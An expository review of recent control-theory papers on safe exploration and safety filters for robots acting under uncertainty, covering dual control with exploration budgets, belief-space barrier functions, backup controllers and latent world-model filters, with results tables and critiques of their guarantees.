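Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, make exploration a separate decision. Their framework, Dual-gatekeeper, allows an exploratory manoeuvre only if it passes a safety check and fits within a budget. They assume bounded disturbances and constant unknown parameters in a known range. Each time the controller replans, it goes through these steps:

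1. It plans a normal trajectory for the mission.
2. For several durations, it generates a candidate manoeuvre that trades mission cost against information about the parameters. It pairs each candidate with a backup plan that continues the mission without exploring.
3. It checks both plans for safety, including the switch from the candidate to the backup.
4. It rejects candidates that would exceed the exploration budget.
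5. Among the rest, it picks the one with the highest predicted reduction in uncertainty, discounted for longer manoeuvres. If none remains, it follows a safe backup or continues its previous plan.
6. It carries out the chosen manoeuvre and uses the measurements to narrow the range of possible parameters.

For the cart with unknown motor strength, one candidate plan could be to drive backwards at full power for one step, then approach the wall as usual.

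The budget B limits the total predicted cost of exploring:

sum of max(0, candidate's predicted cost − backup's predicted cost) ≤ B

Naveed and colleagues stress that this limit doesn't cover the actual extra cost, which depends on the unknown parameters and the disturbances. The safety condition is separate, so unused budget doesn't allow the controller to violate it.

In the strict version of the safety check, the controller computes a tube around each plan that contains the states the system could reach under every possible parameter value and disturbance. The candidate plan's tube must stay within the safe states, and its input must leave enough room for feedback. At the moment of switching, the candidate's tube must also lie inside the backup's tube. The system therefore reaches a state from which the backup is safe, whatever happens during the manoeuvre.

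The theorem guarantees that the system respects all its state and input limits. It assumes that a suitable backup plan is available whenever the controller replans, whereas standard MPC proofs establish this from a terminal set. The old backup remains safe until the planned end of the mission, which makes this gap less serious.

Naveed and colleagues tested the strict version on three obstacle courses, using a simulated quadrotor with an unknown drag coefficient between 0 and 1. They also simulated a racing car with unknown tyre friction and used a probabilistic safety check for it. The table gives completion times in seconds.

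| Method | Quadrotor, course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Racing lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 | 244.85 |
| Passive learning | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 | 77.10 |
| Weighted reward for information | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 | 77.90 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 | 76.40 |

Passive learning alone accounted for most of the improvement. Dual-gatekeeper took about 8% less time than passive learning on the first course, but only about 1% less in the other three tests. The weighted-reward method reduced uncertainty slightly more in every test but was slower than passive learning. On the racetrack, it spent 71 seconds on informative driving, while Dual-gatekeeper spent 10.5 seconds.

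Dual-gatekeeper never used more than about 8% of its exploration budget, so these tests provide little evidence of how it behaves when the budget is tight.

### What a 5% check means on a slippery road

The racing car's backup follows the normal racing plan for a while and then switches to driving slowly along the centre of the track. Naveed and colleagues assume the slow driving is safe for every possible friction value, but the backup as a whole is not safe by construction, so the controller simulates each plan 1,000 times with random friction and disturbances before accepting it. It accepts the plan only if an upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is within a tolerance, such as 5%. With 22 failures in 1,000 simulations, the bound is 4.1%.

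The theorem covers one round of planning at a time, with 95% confidence in these tests. It doesn't bound the probability of failure over a whole lap, and it covers the limits only at discrete moments.

Another weakness is that the simulations draw friction evenly from the range still possible, whereas the real road has one value. In one test, the true friction was 0.45, the lowest value allowed, and after 0.3 seconds the controller had narrowed the range to between 0.45 and 0.579. A plan that fails whenever friction is below 0.452 would fail in only about 1.6% of the simulations, so it would almost certainly pass a 5% check, yet it would fail every time on this road.

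The test results fit this concern. The plans the controller accepted at tolerances of 5% and 10% exceeded the tyre-force limits, while the plan accepted at 1% stayed within them for the eight seconds simulated. Naveed and colleagues consider the violations consistent with the tolerances, but note that these violations don't establish failure rates for a whole lap. The strict version avoids the problem because its tubes cover every friction value in the range, however unlikely.

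### Hidden parameters and hidden states

Both versions of Dual-gatekeeper assume that the controller observes the state exactly. The quadrotor's drag is unknown, but its position and speed are known. If the controller had to estimate position and speed, both tubes would need an extra margin for the estimation error, and the method for narrowing the parameter range would have to allow for it too. An exploratory manoeuvre could also make the position estimate worse while improving the drag estimate.

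| Method | What is hidden | What holds for limits on the state | How the controller chooses to probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehr and Bitmead | State, from a finite set | Nothing in the disease example; chance constraints in the general theory | Optimal policy over beliefs |
| Arcari and colleagues | Parameters and type of fault | Nothing | Scenario tree |
| Messerer and colleagues | Continuous state | Penalty on expected violation | Predicted accuracy of the estimate |
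| Parsi and colleagues | Parameters | Hard limits | Cost for the parameters expected to remain |
| Hu and Fisac | A person's intentions | Soft limits in the tests | Scenario tree |
| Naveed and colleagues, strict version | Parameters | Hard limits | Most informative safe manoeuvre within the budget |
| Naveed and colleagues, sampled version | Parameters | Limited probability of failure per plan | Most informative accepted manoeuvre within the budget |

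The methods that enforce hard limits on the state all assume it is observed exactly. Those that treat the state as hidden offer, in the forms described here, at most chance constraints or penalties. In a finite POMDP, however, a planner can already combine hard limits with information seeking. A tree search that accounts for future observations will seek information when it is useful, and a shield blocks unsafe ways of getting it.

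For a continuous system, a designer could try to extend the two tubes of Parsi and colleagues to a state that is only estimated. The hard limits would apply to every state and parameter value consistent with the measurements so far, and predicted measurements would affect only the cost function. The margins from the previous section would still apply, and with a poor sensor they may leave too little input for probing.

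## Can a separate safety filter protect an agent that acts under uncertainty?

A planner that handles both the task and the safety limits has to use one time step for both, although the task favours a longer step and safety a shorter one. Suppose a robot has enough computing power to plan 20 steps ahead. With 0.1-second steps, it can correct a dangerous movement almost at once, but its plans cover only two seconds, which may be too short for a detour to a place where it can determine its position. With one-second steps, its plans cover 20 seconds, but at a speed of one metre per second it travels a metre before it can react.

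Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, argue that this conflict is a reason to handle safety separately. In their design, slower controllers pursue the goal and gather information, while a fast safety filter changes their proposed input only as much as needed to keep the robot safe. The filter has the same role for continuous inputs as a shield has for actions in a finite POMDP.

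### A barrier in front of the wall

Many safety filters use a control barrier function. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the cart with a wall at 10, h can be 10 − x. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the controller has an available input that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. The condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one.

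If the cart can set its speed u directly, h falls at rate u and the condition becomes u ≤ α(10 − x). With α = 1 per second, the cart may approach the wall at a speed of up to 1 from position 9, but only 0.1 from position 9.9. The filter solves a small optimisation problem many times per second:

minimise (u − proposed u)²

subject to u ≤ 10 − x and the cart's own speed limit

At 9.9, the filter cuts a proposed speed of 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves one of 0.05 unchanged. It finds the speed to use by solving a quadratic program, which computers can do very quickly.

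The filter is fast because it checks only the current state and input, whereas MPC checks a whole plan. The hard part is finding h. If the cart controls its acceleration instead of its speed, 10 − x no longer works because a fast cart close to the wall can't brake in time, so h must also subtract the stopping distance.

The filter also needs the true value of x. If it uses an estimate of the position instead, the cart can pass the wall, as it can under MPC. One remedy is to apply the barrier to the belief rather than to a single estimate. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) uses barrier functions to verify that the probability of being in an unsafe state stays below a limit at every step. Vahs and colleagues use barrier functions to choose inputs.

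### Gathering information with a Lyapunov function

Vahs and colleagues represent the belief by thousands of particles. Between measurements, each particle moves according to the robot's dynamics with its own random noise. When a measurement arrives, the program resamples the particles, favouring those that make the measurement likely. Three controllers then act on this cloud of particles:

- A reference controller steers the average position of the particles towards the goal, as if the robot were certain to be there.
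- An information-gathering controller changes that input when the robot needs to find out more about its position.
- The safety filter corrects the result.

The robot first needs a measure of how well it knows its position. Vahs and colleagues use conformal prediction, which turns a set of samples into a bound on a new value. Given 99 independent samples and one new value from the same distribution, the new value is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is no larger than the 95th smallest sample with probability 95%. This works for a distribution of any shape. Applying the method to the particles' distances from their average gives a radius around that average that contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The robot counts as localised once this radius is below a target.

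A Lyapunov function is positive until a system reaches its goal and decreases on the way there. In this design the goal is to be localised, and the function W assigns a number to each belief. The information-gathering controller considers only inputs for which

expected W after the next measurement ≤ c × current W

where c is between 0 and 1. Among these inputs, it picks the one closest to the reference controller's proposal. The robot therefore gathers information in a way that takes it towards the goal where possible.

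Nobody can write down W by hand for a belief described by more than 10,000 numbers, so Vahs and colleagues learn it by reinforcement learning. Until the robot is localised, each step adds a penalty of 1 plus the amount by which the radius exceeds the target. W is the lowest expected sum of these penalties from the current belief, with later penalties discounted by a factor γ. Driving towards an informative place lowers W even before the robot's uncertainty falls. A method that looks only one measurement ahead would miss this benefit.

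They prove that this W satisfies the condition, within limits. Since the cost of each step is at least 1, the expected next value under the best policy is at most (W − 1)/γ. For γ = 0.99 and W = 50, that is about 49.5. With this γ, the bound guarantees a decrease only while W is below 100.

The proof covers only the exact optimal W, which a trained neural network approximates. In a simple test with two particles and 10,000 random starting beliefs, the learned function satisfied the decrease condition in about 98% of cases, although the robot ended up localised in every case.

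### What the belief filter guarantees

For each particle, the safety filter records the lowest value of h since the last measurement. It ranks the particles by this value, sets aside the most endangered ones, and finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies a barrier condition for all the others. With 1,000 particles and a permitted risk of 1%, it sets aside nine.

Vahs and colleagues prove that the true state then stays safe between two measurements with a probability of at least 99%. For M such intervals with a risk of r each, the probability of staying safe throughout is at least (1 − r)ᴹ. To keep the total risk at or below δ, the designer therefore sets

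r = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)

The paper mistakenly gives this as 1 − δ^(1/M). For a total risk of 5% over 50 intervals, the correct risk per interval is about 0.1%. The printed formula gives 5.8%, which would only guarantee a total risk of at most 95%.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The particles are independent samples from the true belief.** Resampling achieves this only approximately with a finite number of particles, and a wrong model of the sensor or the motion would also break it.
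- **The filter's optimisation problem always has a solution.** The filter has to push back ever harder as a particle gets closer to danger, because random motion could carry it across. If the noise has constant strength σ, the required speed away from the boundary grows roughly as σ²/h, which no real motor can supply for every h. In one of the simulations σ is 0.01, so a top speed of 10 is enough until a particle is about 0.00001 from the boundary. The gap matters more for the proof than for the robot.
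- **A measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one.** This can happen if a reading favours the endangered particles that the filter had ignored, so that resampling copies them many times. Vahs and colleagues did not observe it in their tests.

The proof also treats the true state as one more sample alongside the particles. But the filter chooses its input to protect the particles, without access to the true state, so the true state may be slightly less safe than they are. With thousands of particles and only one or two inputs to choose, the difference is probably small.

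The guarantees for the experiments are weak. At a risk of 1% per interval, the guaranteed probability of safety over 50 measurements is only 60.5%. In one environment, Vahs and colleagues had to allow 10% per interval because the robot would otherwise not have moved from its uncertain starting position. Runs in that environment last up to ten seconds with five measurements per second, so the guaranteed probability of safety for a full-length run is about 0.5%. The much higher safety rates in the tests are empirical results that don't follow from the theorem.

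### Comparison with constrained tree search

In a simulation called Constrained Lightdark, a robot starts anywhere between −10 and 10 on a line and has to come within 1 of the origin without reaching 10, but its measurements are most accurate at the edge of the unsafe area. In Constrained Antenna, a robot moves in two dimensions and measures only its distance from an antenna, so its belief can take complicated shapes. Vahs and colleagues ran each controller 100 times per environment.

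The table compares the full design with partial versions of it and with CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, two of the dual-ascent tree-search planners that Jamgochian and colleagues built. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal and stays safe throughout. The times are the planning steps.

| Controller | Lightdark: reached goal | Lightdark: stayed safe | Lightdark: success | Antenna: reached goal | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: success |
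|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, 1 s | 72% | 69% | 40% | – | – | – |
| CPOMCPOW, 0.1 s | 52% | 86% | 47% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW, 1 s | 90% | 35% | 35% | – | – | – |
| CPFT-DPW, 0.1 s | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Reference only | 51% | 100% | 51% | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Reference and filter | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Reference and information gathering | 100% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 41% | 40% |
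| All three | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 95% |

The tree-search results in Lightdark fit the argument about time steps, since shorter steps made both planners safer but less likely to reach the goal. The versions with only some of the components show why the filter isn't enough alone. In Antenna, adding it to the reference controller raised the share of safe runs from 37% to 98%, but the robot hardly ever reached the goal because it never learned its position well enough to pass the unsafe area. Information gathering without a filter did very badly in Lightdark, where the best measurements are at the edge of the unsafe area.

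The comparison with tree search doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the layered design. The two tree-search planners limit an expected cost, while the task requires limiting the probability of failure. Vahs and colleagues had to translate one problem into the other, using distance from the goal as a negative reward and distance from the unsafe area to define the cost. They also trained a neural network for their own design in each environment beforehand, whereas the baselines plan online. A fairer test would include a chance-constrained planner such as ConstrainedZero and put the same safety filter behind each tree search.

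### When the filter and the planner disagree

In a third environment, Constrained Bumper, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls, and its bump sensor is wrong 1% of the time. Vahs and colleagues used this environment to vary how quickly W has to fall. In this version of the condition, the expected decrease in W per measurement must be at least η, or all of W if W is smaller than η.

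| Controller | Reached goal | Stayed safe | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localise fully, then go to the goal | 95% | 97% | 7.54 m |
| η = 2 | 96% | 97% | 7.19 m |
| η = 0.4 | 97% | 88% | 4.22 m |
| η = 0.1 | 82% | 89% | 3.07 m |

A smaller η lets the robot postpone its bumps until it is near the goal, which shortens the path. It also made the robot less safe, even though the filter and its permitted risk stayed the same. At η = 0.1 the theory allows the robot about 800 measurements to localise itself, but a run has only 50, so some robots ran out of time. Safety therefore still depends on the rest of the system when a filter of this kind is used.

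The controllers can also block each other. In one run, the robot bumped into the right-hand wall and its particles split into separate groups. The path to the goal would have taken one group through the unsafe area, so the filter held the robot still until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues detect this problem by checking whether W has stopped falling. When the robot gathers no information for more than a second, a modified controller moves it in the direction that lowers W fastest. This freed the robot in the example, but they don't prove that it always will.

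One advantage of the separation is that the learned W depends only on the map, not the goal. The same W worked without retraining when the robot had to follow a circle instead of reaching a target, but a new map would require retraining.

Vahs and colleagues also tested the design on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness in two dimensions. The platform represented a spacecraft robot whose cameras have failed, so it knew the map but could locate itself only by detecting impacts with the walls. A motion-capture system supplied its velocity, with added noise. With 8,000 particles, the information-gathering controller ran 10 times per second and the filter 50 times. In one run the robot bumped into the top wall, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again before settling at its goal. The method worked in real time on hardware with a W learned entirely in simulation,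 but there were too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

### A filter with a backup controller

The belief filter allows a small risk at every interval. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a hard guarantee, provided that the estimation error never exceeds a known bound. It also addresses the difficulty of finding a barrier function for a system with limited inputs.

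The designer provides a backup controller and a small backup set in which that controller can keep the system forever, despite estimation errors. For a car, the backup controller could brake, and the backup set could contain states near a standstill. The filter then works as follows:

1. It predicts where the backup controller would take the system over the next few seconds, starting from the current estimate.
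2. It surrounds this prediction with a tube wide enough to contain the true trajectory.
3. It changes the proposed input as little as possible, subject to barrier conditions that keep the whole tube safe and its end inside the backup set.
4. If no input satisfies these conditions, it switches to the backup controller.

Suppose a car's position estimate is accurate to within 0.3 metres and its speed estimate to within 0.1 metres per second. If braking takes two seconds, the position error can grow to 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 metres, so the predicted stopping point must be at least that far from an obstacle. The backup set plays the same role as the terminal set in MPC.

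The theorem guarantees that the true state and the input stay within their limits at all times. It assumes bounded sensor noise, a correct bound on the estimation error and a backup controller that meets the conditions above. Van Wijk and colleagues leave out disturbances to the motion, such as gusts, to focus on estimation errors. For nonlinear systems, their general formula can make the tube very wide. If errors can grow exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, the bound after three seconds is about 20 times the initial one. They offer an alternative that uses the backup controller's tendency to shrink errors.

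Two simulations tested the method. In one, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation below 0.1 radians per second using a noisy gyroscope. A standard backup filter that treated the estimate as the true state broke the limit, while the new filter kept to it. The optimisation problem always had a solution in these tests. However, the spacecraft's error bound was an assumption, and the other simulation left out some terms of the theoretical condition for simplicity.

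Their filter needs a single estimate with a reasonably small error. The robot in Constrained Bumper starts with a belief spread over a large area, so a tube that covered every possible position would leave little or no room to move. The belief filter can handle such a start because it is allowed to ignore a small share of the possibilities.

### When the state leaves out the danger

These filters rely on a state the designer defines, such as position and speed. For hazards such as spilling food, it is hard to say which variables matter or how they evolve. A latent world model instead learns from data to compress camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and to predict how each action will change it.

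Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter on such a model. People or software label images as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns a score ℓ(z) that is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates

V(z) = the lower of ℓ(z) and the expected V of the next state under the best action

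If V is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does, so the filter takes over just before V drops below zero. On a real robot arm, the filter corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled sweets from an open bag. Nakamura and colleagues point out that any assurance would apply only to the robot's representation of the world.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when that representation omits something important. In their main experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax reached 72°C. One filter learned from an ordinary colour camera and another from the same camera plus an infrared one. The filter that learned from both cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the one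 that learned from the colour camera alone did so in only 15%.

A simple classifier was 87% accurate at telling from colour images whether the wax was too hot, but mostly because the wax was usually safe. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated mutual information, which measures how much an image reduces uncertainty about the safety label. The colour images removed only about 22% of that uncertainty, compared with 80% for infrared.

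A simulated vehicle on a hot surface shows how such a filter can fail. The colour camera does not show that the vehicle has burnt until it leaves the hot area. The filter trained on colour images therefore learned to avoid visible failures by keeping the vehicle there while it overheated. The filter trained on infrared images learned to drive out in time.

The remedy for the wax task was to use infrared images only in training. The world model received colour images but had to predict both colour and infrared images, which forced it to learn how actions affect heat. Its filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. It still detected temperature poorly, stepping in at about 67°C on average, with wide variation, whereas the filter with an infrared camera stepped in at about 71°C.

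A second task involved an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill as it happened, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. The camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% before more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues responded by making the filter more cautious. They used conformal prediction on 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through at most about 12% of movements that cause a spill. The camera-only filter had to stop any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch had to stop only those at 24% or more.

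| Filter | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target, but the camera-only filter did so by also stopping most harmless movements. The threshold also depends on how representative the recorded spills are, so a different bottle or faster pouring could invalidate it.

No filter can reliably enforce a limit on something that its state doesn't represent, because it has to treat different situations alike. Suppose two pans, one at 60°C and one at 71.9°C, produce the same latent state. The filter chooses an action from only the state and the proposed action, so given the same proposal, it does the same thing for both pans. If it leaves them on the hotplate, the hotter one overheats. Always lifting the pan would protect both, but it would also interrupt safe heating. If the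 two situations required opposite actions, as for the robot at the fork in the tunnel, any deterministic filter would fail in one of them.

A state can include a quantity that the sensors don't measure. In a POMDP that includes temperature, the belief would spread over the temperatures consistent with how long the pan has been on the hotplate, and a filter could lift the pan once overheating became too likely. A learned state that leaves out temperature can't express this uncertainty. Collecting more colour images doesn't necessarily help, because the model can predict them well without representing temperature.
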